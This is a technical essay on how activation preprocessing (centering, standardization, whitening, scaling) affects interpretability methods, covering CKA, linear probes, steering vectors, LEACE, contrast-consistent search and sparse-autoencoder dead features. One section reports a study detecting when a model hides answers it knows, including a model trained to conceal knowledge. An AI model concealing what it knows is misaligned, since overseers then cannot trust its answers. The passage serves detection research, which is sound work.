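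The mixture score depends on how many components PCA keeps. In every model with a high score, PCA kept only two components at the layer where the score peaked, even though the models' activations had between 1,024 and 5,120 coordinates. The method always keeps at least two, so in some of these models one component may have covered 98% of the variance. This is very likely in Qwen3-8B, where Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 99.7% of the variance at an early layer.

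Holmström and colleagues then trained linear probes to identify the language of a sentence. At the layers with high mixture scores, probes using only the components PCA had kept did no better than chance, while probes using only the discarded directions were right 96% to 99% of the time. This held for 13 consecutive layers of BLOOM-7.1B, 28 of SmolLM3-3B and between 19 and 23 in the Qwen3 models.

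The scores support this. The sample had equal numbers of tokens from ten languages, so if the remaining components contain no information about language, each token has about a one in ten chance of fitting its own language best, and the mixture score will be about 0.90. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B scored 0.90 and 0.89, which looks like nearly complete sharing but is about what we'd expect from guessing.

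The probes don't show that language identity was "relocated" to the discarded directions, as Holmström and colleagues describe it. If a few tokens develop huge spikes, PC1 captures nearly all of the variance, and PCA discards the directions that encode language even if they haven't changed. Their other results fit this simpler explanation. When they averaged each sentence's tokens before computing the mixture score, the score fell to zero at every layer of the BLOOM models, which suggests that it had depended on differences between individual tokens. In the smallest BLOOM model, instruction tuning raised the mixture score from 0.21 to 0.84 as the number of components fell from 20 to 2. ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37, so the increase in sharing was probably much smaller than the mixture score suggests.

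The study also shows why "anisotropy" is too broad a term to explain such failures. Random activations had an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but explaining 98% of the variance took 3,477 components in OPT and at most two in Qwen3. OPT's activations vary in many directions around a large shared offset, which centering removes. In Qwen3, one direction still dominates after centering. The samples may also differ in which tokens they contain. OPT and XGLM add a special start token by default and Qwen3 doesn't, so excluding special tokens would remove first-token spikes from the OPT and XGLM samples but not from Qwen3's.

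ILO predicted transfer best across the 21 models, with a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for the mixture score and 0.14 for CKA. When Holmström and colleagues compared models within the same family, only ILO was still clearly associated with transfer. ILO finds neighbors by cosine similarity, so an offset shared by all tokens can distort it, but subtracting the mean changed ILO by only 0.003 on average in these models. Holmström and colleagues caution that the change could be larger in a model with a stronger or differently shaped cone. The evidence is limited because there are only five families and models within a family have much in common. Transfer also depends on things other than shared representations, such as how much text in each language the model was trained on.

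### Why CKA missed the differences

CKA varied only between 0.58 and 0.73 across the 21 models. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the narrow cone, arguing that the direction all activations share makes everything look similar. Their own formula for CKA rules out most of this explanation. Let X and Y hold the activations for the same sentences in two languages, with one row per sentence. Then

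CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Before applying the formula, they center each column of X and Y. Adding the same vector to every sentence in a language therefore can't change the result, because centering removes it. If the cone comes from a shared offset, it has no effect on CKA.

Unequal variance is a more likely cause. CKA compares every principal component of X with every principal component of Y and weights each pair by the product of their variances. A component with ten times the variance in both languages therefore counts a hundred times as much. If one component dominates both, the formula reduces to

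CKA ≈ r²

where r is the correlation between the sentences' positions along PC1 in the two languages. CKA then measures agreement on one number per sentence and ignores everything else.

A single outlier can produce this effect. Suppose the embeddings of 1,012 sentences in two languages are unrelated, and each varies equally in 100 directions. CKA will be about 0.10, which is above zero only because the sample is finite. Now suppose that in both languages the same sentence also has a spike 30 times as large as a typical sentence's distance from the mean, in one additional coordinate. CKA rises to about 0.99, although the other 1,011 sentences are as unrelated as before. Centering doesn't prevent this, because one sentence in 1,012 barely moves the mean. ANC stays at about 0.03, because the spike affects only one of the 101 correlations it averages.

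In the multilingual study, sentence length could have a similar effect. Holmström and colleagues averaged each sentence's token activations before computing CKA. If the first token has a spike of 3,000, it adds 150 to the average of a 20-token sentence but 75 to that of a 40-token one. PC1 would then largely reflect sentence length. A long sentence usually has a long translation, so CKA could be fairly high even if the model's representations of the two languages had little else in common.

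The contrast between CKA and ANC supports the idea that variance is the problem. Both use the same sentence averages and ignore a constant offset, but ANC gives every coordinate equal weight, and it predicted transfer far better. However, ANC also requires the same coordinate to behave alike in both languages, while CKA allows any rotation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variance. Dominant variance also can't easily explain the results for OPT and XGLM, which had CKA scores similar to the others' even though their variance was spread over thousands of components. A few leading components could still carry enough variance to control CKA in those models, and counting the components needed to reach 98% of the variance wouldn't reveal it.

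A better test would be to recompute CKA after standardizing each coordinate, and again after leaving the first token out of each sentence's average. If dominant variance is the cause, the new scores should differ more between models and track transfer more closely, especially in Qwen3 and the larger BLOOM models. If they don't, CKA must fail to capture some aspect of shared representations regardless of preprocessing.

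## Linear probes and concept directions

A linear probe needs only one direction that predicts a label, and activations can vary very little along that direction. This is why probes could identify a sentence's language from the directions that PCA had discarded. In theory, centering and whitening don't change the best accuracy a linear probe can reach. In practice, standardization nearly doubled the accuracy of one method for reading answers from activations, but preprocessing changed almost nothing in several other studies. The effect of preprocessing depends on how researchers find the direction and on which model and tokens they use.

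### Why the best accuracy stays the same

Centering, standardization and whitening all have the form y = A(x − μ), where A is a matrix. For centering, A leaves the vector unchanged. For standardization it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and for whitening it is Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. If A has an inverse, we can substitute x = A⁻¹y + μ into the score of any probe:

w·x + a = (A⁻ᵀw)·y + (a + w·μ)

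Here A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The right-hand side is a linear probe on the preprocessed activations, with new weights and a new intercept, and it gives every activation the same score as the original probe. Because the substitution also works in reverse, both versions of the data allow exactly the same linear classifiers, and so have the same best accuracy and lowest training loss.

The proof requires an intercept to absorb the term w·μ. In a probe without one, a constant offset in the activations can serve as a substitute, and centering removes it. A must also be invertible. Whitening fails this condition if the sample has no more activations than coordinates, because some directions then have zero variance, which can't be rescaled to 1.

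Unit-length scaling isn't covered, because it divides each token by a different number. A probe on x/‖x‖ gives a positive score when

w·x + a‖x‖ > 0

so the threshold that w·x has to pass is proportional to the activation's length. If the intercept a is zero, scaling never moves an activation to the other side of the boundary.

The equivalence doesn't fully hold when directions are discarded, either. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 64 principal components and used the same substitution to translate them back to the full activations. Every probe on the components has an equivalent on the full activations, but a probe that relies on any of the discarded directions has no equivalent on the components.

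### What training changes

The proof covers which classifiers exist, not which one training finds. With few examples, many classifiers fit the training data perfectly. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained each probe on about 320 prompts, and their smallest model has activations with 1,024 coordinates. Unless the activations are arranged in some special way, a linear classifier can fit any labeling of 320 points in that many dimensions. The scale of the coordinates affects which of the perfectly fitting classifiers training finds.

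Li and colleagues use the most common method, which adds a penalty α‖w‖² to the loss so that training prefers small weights. If we multiply coordinate i by s > 1, the probe can produce the same scores with the weight wᵢ/s, so the penalty for that coordinate falls from αwᵢ² to αwᵢ²/s². A coordinate with values 100 times as large therefore has a penalty 10,000 times smaller for the same effect on the scores. The same applies to probes on SAE features, whose strengths can also differ greatly.

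In terms of the original weights, the penalty after preprocessing is

α wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w

For standardization this becomes α Σᵢ σᵢ²wᵢ², which penalizes each squared weight in proportion to its coordinate's variance. For whitening it becomes α wᵀΣw, which is α times the variance of the probe's scores. None of these expressions contains μ, so centering alone still has no effect. But some software also penalizes the intercept, and then a large offset does affect the fitted probe.

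With squared error, a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the others keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + α) of the weight it would have without a penalty, where σ² is its variance and α is the penalty strength. With α = 1, a coordinate with a variance of 160,000, like the one with the spike in the five-token example, keeps 99.999% of its weight. A coordinate with a variance of 1 keeps half, and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 1%. After standardization, they all keep half. A penalized probe on raw activations therefore favors outlier dimensions. This helps if those dimensions contain the label, as in the fine-tuned GPT-2 classifiers, and hurts if the label is in ordinary coordinates. Researchers can choose α by testing several values on held-out data, but the same α still applies to coordinates with very different variances.

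Stopping training early has a similar effect. For centered activations and squared error, gradient descent from zero weights has learned a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

of the final weight along a principal component with variance λ after t steps of size η. Training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ₁, so the largest variance limits the step size for every component. If λ₁ is 160,000 and η is 1/160,000, one step is enough for PC1, but after 1,000 steps the probe has learned only 0.6% of its weight along a component with variance 1. Without centering, the squared length of the mean limits the step size in the same way. Centering can therefore improve a probe that stops early, even though it makes no difference to one that trains to the end.

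Whitening is risky when data are scarce. If there are no more training examples than coordinates, whitening the examples with their own covariance and dropping the directions without variance puts every pair exactly the same distance apart, so two nearly identical sentences end up as far apart as two unrelated ones. Estimating Σ from a large sample of unlabeled activations avoids this problem, and such samples are easy to collect.

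### Differences between averages

Instead of training a probe, many researchers calculate a concept's direction from averages. They subtract the mean activation of examples without the concept, μ₀, from the mean of examples with it, μ₁:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

They then score an activation x by δ·x, or add a multiple of δ to the model's activations to steer its behavior. Marks and Tegmark called using δ as a classifier "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth*, which studied how language models represent true and false statements.

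A constant offset b does not change δ, because (μ₁ + b) − (μ₀ + b) = μ₁ − μ₀. It adds δ·b to every score, but this does not change their ranking.

This cancellation explains a result from models that generate both text and images. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found that image and text activations occupy separate regions in the model UniAR. In its middle layers, the average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the happy-minus-sad direction from images had a cosine of 0.47 with the one from text, because each subtraction removes what all images, or all sentences, have in common. Even randomly chosen pairs of image and sentence activations had a cosine of about 0.65, so Zeng and colleagues had to scale the activations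 to unit length and center them before comparing the averages themselves.

Rare spikes don't always cancel when a researcher averages over all tokens, because a first-token spike adds more to the mean of short texts than to that of long ones, as in the multilingual comparison. If texts with the concept are longer or shorter than the others, δ partly reflects text length. Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues avoid this in their main analyses by taking one activation per text, from its last token.

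Outlier dimensions with a large variance are a more serious problem. Suppose the label shifts each of 1,000 coordinates by 1, and each has a standard deviation of 1 within a class. Another coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and no connection with the label. With 100 examples per class, the two class means typically differ by about 14 in that coordinate by chance. When we score new examples by projecting them onto the difference between the class means, the useful coordinates separate the classes by 1,000, but the useless one adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400. If the coordinates vary independently, accuracy is only 64%, when it would be almost perfect without the useless coordinate. Standardization divides both the accidental difference and the coordinate's values by 100, which makes the noise negligible.

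### The Gemma-3 result

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) found an improvement of this kind in a real model. The method is meant to detect when a model knows an answer but hides it. Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the activation at the last token of each option. For questions the model can answer, Dingeto subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the correct one, then averages these differences to get a direction. On a new question, the method picks the option that scores highest along this direction.

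In Google's Gemma-3, this method found the concealed answer only 38.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Standardizing each coordinate before calculating the direction raised the figure to 73.5%. The improvement must come from rescaling, because centering can't affect this method. Any offset cancels when Dingeto calculates the direction, and it adds the same amount to every option's score within a question.

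In a stricter analysis without standardization, the method reached only 34.0% on Gemma-3 even when the model answered honestly. Also without standardization, it reached 89.1% on a model trained to hide its knowledge. The low figure therefore also wasn't caused by the model hiding its answers, and the failure was specific to the scale of Gemma-3's activations. This fits the survey of recent open models, in which Gemma 3 27B had the largest values.

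Dingeto also trained a logistic probe on standardized activations, with similar results, but reports no logistic probe on raw ones. A trained probe can give a noisy coordinate a small weight, so it might have done well on raw activations too. The experiment is strong evidence that differences of averages are fragile on raw activations, but it doesn't show that trained probes are.

### Steering with the mean of one class

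Some concepts have no obvious opposite. A researcher who wants a model to write fantasy can collect fantasy stories, but it's unclear what to subtract from them. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write an activation from such a collection as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

where f is the direction of the concept, b is an offset common to all text, and vᵢ is everything else. Averaging many activations removes vᵢ, if it is as likely to point one way as another, and leaves αf + b. Jorgensen and colleagues subtract the average over general text, which is approximately b.

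The offset b can easily be larger than the concept component αf. If b has length 10, αf has length 1, and the two are perpendicular, the uncentered vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with f. Steering more strongly with this vector adds ten times as much offset as concept.

Jorgensen and colleagues compared average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL with the model's vocabulary. Without centering, the same five words were closest for all three genres, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centering, the closest words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

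Centering also improved steering. One experiment averaged activations from examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to GPT-J's activations on prompts without any examples. At layer 15, the model answered correctly 45.7% of the time across six tasks with centering and 29.2% without it. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French.

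However, centering didn't help at every layer, and it didn't help most at the layers with the most anisotropy. The effect of adding extra offset must therefore depend not only on the offset's size but also on how much it changes what later layers compute, which could be very little in some cases. Steering methods that subtract one prompt's activations from another's, such as "Hate" from "Love", already cancel the offset b. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that these methods may center implicitly, which would explain why they work without any preprocessing.

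### Whitening and the linear discriminant

Standardization treats coordinates one at a time, while whitening also accounts for how they vary together. If we whiten the activations and then score them with the difference of their class means, we get

(Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀδ) · (Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ(x − μ)) = (Σ⁻¹δ)·(x − μ)

In terms of the original activations, the weight vector is therefore

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is the linear discriminant, a classifier from the 1930s. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other direction separates them better. Using the covariance within each class instead of the total covariance Σ gives the same direction, because the two matrices differ only by a multiple of δδᵀ.

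Suppose a label shifts two coordinates by 1 each, and their variances within a class are 100 and 0.01. The plain difference of means, (1, 1), weights them equally, so noise in the first coordinate dominates the score and accuracy is 54%. The linear discriminant's weights are proportional to (0.01, 100), and its accuracy is almost 100%.

In this example, standardization would work as well as whitening, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class and the second one separates the classes cleanly after rescaling. Standardization wouldn't be enough if the coordinates shared noise. If the first coordinate contains the label plus a large random value and the second contains only that random value, a good classifier subtracts the second from the first. Whitening recovers this subtraction, but standardization leaves the second coordinate with almost no weight, because its class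 means barely differ.

Marks and Tegmark used both versions of mass-mean probing. They took δ, which describes how activations change when a concept is present, as their candidate for the direction that represents truth. To classify statements like those in the training data, they used Σ⁻¹δ, which describes how best to detect the concept given everything else that varies.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

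LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both directions to remove a concept from activations. For a concept with two classes, its formula simplifies to

x ↦ x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE measures the concept with the linear discriminant and removes that amount along the difference of means. Afterward both classes have the same mean, μ, so no linear classifier trained on the result can achieve a lower loss than one that always gives the same prediction.

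Projecting out δ is simpler and also makes the class means equal, but it can damage the activations much more than LEACE does. In the example with variances of 100 and 0.01 and equally large classes, projection changes an activation by a mean squared distance of 50.5, compared with 0.52 for LEACE. Projection removes three quarters of the first coordinate's variance, although that variance has almost nothing to do with the label. The same would happen in a real model if δ included an outlier dimension.

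We can work out from the formulas how each method responds to preprocessing, assuming there is enough data to invert Σ and training converges.

| Method | Effect of a constant offset | Effect of rescaling a coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty, with an intercept | None | None |
| Probe with a penalty on the weights only | None | Can change the classifier |
| Mean of one class | Changes the direction | Can change the ranking |
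| Difference of class means | None | Can change the ranking |
| Linear discriminant | None | None |
| LEACE | None | None |

The guarantee that comes with equal class means applies only to the data as a whole. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words like "walk" that can be a noun or a verb. They calculated the average difference between nouns and verbs across all the words and projected that direction out of every activation. They then trained a separate probe for each word. In Pythia-1.4B, these probes still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled. The model represents part of speech partly in ways specific to each word, and removing the average difference can leave these word-specific differences in place. LEACE would also leave them in place if it were fitted to all the words together.

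### Normalization in contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looks for a truth direction without any labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". A probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training minimizes

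(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second asks the probe to be confident.

A probe that only detects the word "yes" would satisfy both terms perfectly. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the "yes" and "no" statements separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

A simple model shows why separate means are necessary. Let q be the content of a question, s the effect of the word "yes", and τ the direction of truth. The number t is 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The two activations are then

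x₊ = q + s + tτ and x₋ = q − s − tτ

Centering all the activations together subtracts the average of q, leaving s and −s in place. Subtracting separate means gives

(q − q̄) + (t − t̄)τ and (q − q̄) − (t − t̄)τ

where a bar marks an average over questions. The effect of the word is gone, but questions with different answers still differ along τ. The method fails if every question has the same answer, because t − t̄ is then always zero.

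Subtracting separate means for true and false statements would make the two class means equal, as LEACE does, and erase the information the method is looking for. Separate centering is therefore useful for removing a difference that researchers know about and want to ignore. Other differences between the two statements can remain, however, and Dingeto notes that later work has questioned whether methods like this find knowledge or just the most noticeable feature of the text.

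Dingeto's method can also work almost without labels, using another kind of local centering. Subtracting the average of a question's options from each option removes the content of the question, and the top principal component of what remains points roughly toward correct answers. This component identified the correct answer 81.2% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 82.5% for the direction based on labels. Dingeto still used labels to choose which component to keep. We expect this version to be especially sensitive to outlier dimensions, because a coordinate with a huge variance could become the top component even if it is unrelated to the answer.

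### When preprocessing makes little difference

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared probes on raw activations with probes on activations scaled to unit length, using seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Their accuracy never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points. Scaling raised accuracy in 10 of the 28 model-dataset pairs, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 5. Probes given only an activation's length were right between 45% and 58% of the time, close to guessing.

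The choice of token explains much of this. Aparin and Gaintseva took their concept directions from the last token of each prompt. At that position, the standard deviation of activation lengths was only 6% to 9% of their mean in the Llama and Qwen models, so scaling divides every activation by nearly the same number. Across all the tokens in a prompt, the figure ranged from 126% to 479% in these models, mainly because the first token's activation is so long. We therefore can't infer from this result how scaling would affect a probe trained on every token.

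Gemma-2-9B is a better test because its activation lengths varied by 53% even at the last token, and scaling still made almost no difference. But Gemma's probes were less accurate than those of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B on all four datasets. On movie reviews, for example, Gemma's reached 75% and Llama's reached 84%. A few large coordinates may have made training harder, as they did for Dingeto's method. Unit-length scaling can't fix that because it divides every coordinate of an activation by the same number. Training the same probes on standardized activations would test whether large coordinates were the problem.

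An activation's length can also affect the model's output even when it doesn't affect a probe's result. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations toward a concept's direction until their cosine similarity with it was 0.7. Perplexity rose to 152 times its normal level when they kept each activation's original length, but only to 84 times when they made it 20% longer. The extra length had little effect on how strongly the concept appeared in the text.

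Houghton and colleagues checked the effect of coordinate scale in their study of nouns and verbs. They split the average activation for each combination of word and part of speech into a component for the word, a component for the part of speech, and an interaction specific to that combination. The calculation already subtracts the overall mean, so only the scale of the coordinates could matter. At the last layer of six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changed the interaction's share by at most 0.004.

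PC1 is much less dominant in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B than in earlier layers, so the last layer is a mild test, at least in that model. The other three models were trained on only about 100 million words of text, repeated 20 times, and standardization changed almost nothing in them. Standardization had a larger effect on other measurements in the Pythia models. In Pythia-1.4B, it lowered the class's share from 0.124 to 0.086.

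In their study of rhetorical questions, Yao and colleagues tested a different operation, keeping only the top 64 principal components of the activations before computing the difference of means. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, differed by less than 0.01 from the result on full activations. They argue that the remaining directions hold little useful information because the 64th component explains well below 1% of the variance.

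The variance of one component isn't enough to support this argument, since thousands of smaller ones could add up to a lot. Low-variance directions also have little influence on a difference-of-means score. If the two classes are equally large, δ's component along a direction with variance λ can't exceed 2√λ, however well that direction separates them. A trained probe can give a low-variance direction a large weight, so the comparison doesn't show that trained probes would lose nothing. It also doesn't test for distortion by outliers, because the top 64 components keep the directions with the most variance.

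### The same accuracy from different directions

Preprocessing can change a probe's weights without changing its predictions. After standardization, the same classifier has weights σᵢwᵢ instead of wᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of dimension i. The cosine between two probes, which researchers often interpret as a measure of how closely two concepts are related, therefore depends on the scale of each activation dimension.

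Suppose two concepts have mean differences (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and the variances within each class are 10,000, 1 and 1. The mean differences have a cosine of 0.99, which suggests that the concepts are almost the same. The linear discriminants computed from the same data are (0.001, 1, 0) and (0.001, 0, 1), with a cosine of almost 0, which suggests that the concepts are unrelated.

Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between mean differences and trained probes in real models. They compared prompts that differed in how they described the model's situation, such as whether its answer would be graded or whether it was an expert. For six such distinctions, a single principal component explained 68% to 97% of the variance among the mean differences. The trained probes were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06. They conclude that the mean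 differences share a signal that someone has modified the prompt, and that the probes isolate six independent states within it.

Outlier dimensions could produce the same pattern. A few high-variance coordinates would dominate every raw difference, while a trained probe could give them little weight. The small cosines are also weaker evidence of independence than they seem. With fewer examples than coordinates, much of each probe's direction can come from chance details of its training data, and unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Repeating the comparison on standardized activations, with more prompts, would help separate these explanations.

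Yao and colleagues show that directions with similar accuracy can differ considerably. On their Reddit data, trained probes ranked rhetorical questions only slightly better than the difference of means did, but the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Only about a quarter of the questions that either method placed in its top fifth were in the top fifth of both, compared with 11% for two random selections.

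They interpret this as evidence that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions. But if some directions have much more variance than others, δ and Σ⁻¹δ will usually differ even for a single concept. Their comparison between datasets is more convincing because it uses the same method for both. Difference-of-means directions from Twitter and Reddit had a cosine of at most about 0.4. On Reddit comments, the Reddit direction ranked long arguments highly, while the Twitter direction ranked short, abrupt questions highly. Rankings are also a better basis for comparison than cosines because they don't change when we rewrite the same classifier in other units.

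Using a direction for steering requires one more conversion. To convert from standardized to raw coordinates, a weight is divided by the coordinate's standard deviation, while a shift in the activations is multiplied by it. If the standard deviation is 400, a weight of 0.5 on the standardized coordinate becomes 0.00125 on the raw one, and a shift of 0.5 becomes 200. A researcher who calculates a difference of means on standardized activations and adds it to the model without converting it back will shift this coordinate 400 times too little.

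Even a correctly converted direction may not affect the model. In the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which had 235 billion parameters, a probe classified prompts with perfect accuracy by whether they asked for an explanation for a researcher or for a five-year-old. But adding the probe's direction to the activations hardly changed how technical the answers were.

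## Sparse autoencoders: a large mean and dead features

A linear probe can absorb a constant offset in its intercept, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can in principle do the same with its bias b, but a large offset can leave most of an SAE's features dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same design and settings on a range of models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, while on AlphaFold3 72% were dead after training in one comparison and 98% in another, perhaps because the runs differed in length.

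If 70% of an SAE's 32,000 features are dead, it has at most 9,600 directions to work with. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) lists the unpredictability of feature death among its lessons from training SAEs. In the paper's standard SAEs for Gemma-7B's residual stream, the share of live features ranged from 1.1% to 99.9%. Simon and colleagues saw death rates between 20% and 80% across the layers of ESM3 with identical settings, which suggests that the activations themselves are a cause.

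### A constant part and a varying part

Suppose both of the SAE's biases start at zero. A feature's score on an activation x is then w·x, where w is the feature's row in the encoder matrix. Splitting x into the mean and the deviation from it gives

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. Only the second depends on what the input contains.

Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates, one of which is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Since w has length 1, the varying part of the score also has a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds a constant 10 to the score, which makes it positive on practically every input, while a weight of −0.01 makes it practically never positive. If w is random, its weight on the large coordinate is typically about 0.03 in size, so only about one feature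 in ten has a weight close enough to zero for the sign of its score to depend on the input.

With TopK, even a feature with a moderately positive constant part can be dead, because features with larger constant parts take all k places on every input. Simon and colleagues call a feature "dead-by-ReLU" if its score is never positive and "dead-by-TopK" if it never ranks among the k highest.

### Predicting the death rate

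The offset ratio γ compares the two parts of the score:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here σ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations, so ‖σ‖² is the total variance. The death rates before training follow from γ.

At the start of training, w is a random direction in d dimensions, so its inner product with any fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. The constant part w·μ therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across features. For a typical feature, the varying part has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d across inputs.

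Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead if it is active on none of N = 100,000 test inputs. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Among N normal values, the largest is about C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) standard deviations above the mean, which is 4.26 here. Even on its best input, then, a feature's score stays negative if

w·μ < −C‖σ‖/√d

Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of w·μ turns this into a probability:

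P(score never positive) = Φ(−C/γ)

For TopK, the score must pass a higher bar than zero. When γ is large, the constant parts almost entirely determine the ranking, so the bar is nearly the same on every input. With n features it lies t standard deviations above the average constant part, where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Replacing zero with this bar gives

P(never in the top k) = Φ(t − C/γ)

This second figure also includes the features whose scores are never positive.

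For γ = 8, k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42 and C/γ is 0.53. The first formula gives Φ(−0.53), or about 30%, and the second gives Φ(1.89), or about 97%. Only about 240 of the 8,192 features are ever active. By the same reasoning, about 13 of those are active on every test input, so only how strongly they fire carries information about the input.

The number of dimensions cancels out of both formulas, so γ is comparable across models of different widths. The formulas also depend only on the mean's length, so one coordinate with a mean of 1,000 has the same effect as ten coordinates with means of about 316. Outlier dimensions often make the mean long, but features would die just as often if a mean of the same length were spread over every coordinate.

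If every activation has length 1, then ‖μ‖² and ‖σ‖² add up to 1, and the average cosine similarity between random activations is γ²/(1 + γ²). The table gives this cosine and the predicted death rates for the same k and n.

| γ | Average cosine | Score never positive | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 0.985 | 30% | 97% |
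| 15 | 0.996 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 1.00 | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column is a rough estimate when γ is below about 3, because the bar then varies noticeably between inputs. Timkey and van Schijndel's average cosine of 0.640 for layer 11 of GPT-2 implies a γ of about 1.3 and a death rate of 22%. Simon and colleagues measured a death rate of 32.7% at that layer before training.

The formula matches the measured rates more closely where the offset is large. AlphaFold3's activations and those of ESM3's layer 9 both have a γ of about 15, and in both cases about 98% of features were dead at the start, as the formula predicts. But Simon and colleagues also report that 83% of features were initially dead for ESM3, apparently at layer 24, where γ is about 8 and the formula predicts 97%.

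Part of that gap probably comes from the assumption that the varying part is normally distributed. In some ESM3 layers it has heavier tails. At layer 29, the largest of 100,000 values was typically 8.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution, so an occasional input activates a feature that the formula counts as dead. With C = 8, the prediction for γ = 8 falls from 30% to 16% for scores that are never positive, but only from 97% to 92% for the top 64. Heavy tails alone would not bring the second figure down to 83%. The derivation also assumes that the test inputs are independent and that the varying part has about the same spread for every feature. The second assumption fails when nearly all the variance lies along a few directions.

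### Tests on synthetic and real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations in which they could set γ directly. They generated 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, summed five at a time with random positive strengths, and added a constant to one coordinate. Death rates before training rose steadily with γ. They rose in the same way when the researchers fixed the mean and reduced the variance instead, and the pattern held for dictionaries 10 to 100 times as wide as the input and for k between 5 and 100. This is good evidence that the ratio matters rather than the size of the mean alone.

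They then measured γ and the initial death rate at 454 layers of 19 real models. Without any fitting, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 when a dead feature was one whose score is never positive, and 0.89 when it was one that never reaches the top k. A rank correlation shows only that layers with a higher γ tend to have more dead features. The predicted death rates can still be off. In ESM3 and the smaller protein model ESM2-650M, at some layers with γ between 5 and 15, 5% to 15% fewer features than predicted had scores that were never positive. Neighboring layers of a model are also very similar, so the 454 layers provide fewer than 454 independent tests.

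For real models, Simon and colleagues rescale every token's activation to the same length before computing γ, although they train the SAEs on the original activations. Activation length has a large effect on γ, because a few very long activations raise ‖σ‖ much more than ‖μ‖. It does not change which features are dead at the start of training, because multiplying an activation by a positive number multiplies all its feature scores by that number, leaving their signs and order the same.

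In the five-token example, the four ordinary tokens have a mean of length 100 and a ‖σ‖ of 1, so γ is 100. Including the fifth token raises the mean's length to 300 and ‖σ‖ to 400, so γ drops to 0.75, which would make the offset look harmless. After every token is scaled to length 1, γ is about 112.

In the vision model DINOv3-7B, normalization raised γ by a factor of 5.3 at the median layer and 16.9 at the most extreme one. Without normalization, layers with a higher γ had fewer dead features (correlation −0.61). Normalization raised γ by a median factor of 2.5 in GPT-2 and only 1.1 in ESM3, whose token vectors already have similar lengths.

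### Why training repairs the damage slowly

Training can remove the constant part by moving b from zero to μ, but this can take a very long time. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the feature's weights get no gradient from the error. The feature can become active only if some other part of the SAE changes.

Features with positive scores that never reach the top k recover fairly quickly. At first, the few features that point along μ are active on every input and learn to reconstruct the mean, which requires very high strengths. Their strengths then fall, which lowers the score other features need to reach the top k. In synthetic data with γ = 20, most of the features initially kept out of the top k became active within about 200,000 training steps, even when Simon and colleagues held b fixed at zero.

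Features with negative scores on every input need b to move. With b fixed, they stayed dead permanently. With b free, they recovered only as fast as it approached the mean:

| γ (synthetic data) | Share of the mean learned by b | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% | 200,000 |
| about 20 | about 90% | 2 million |
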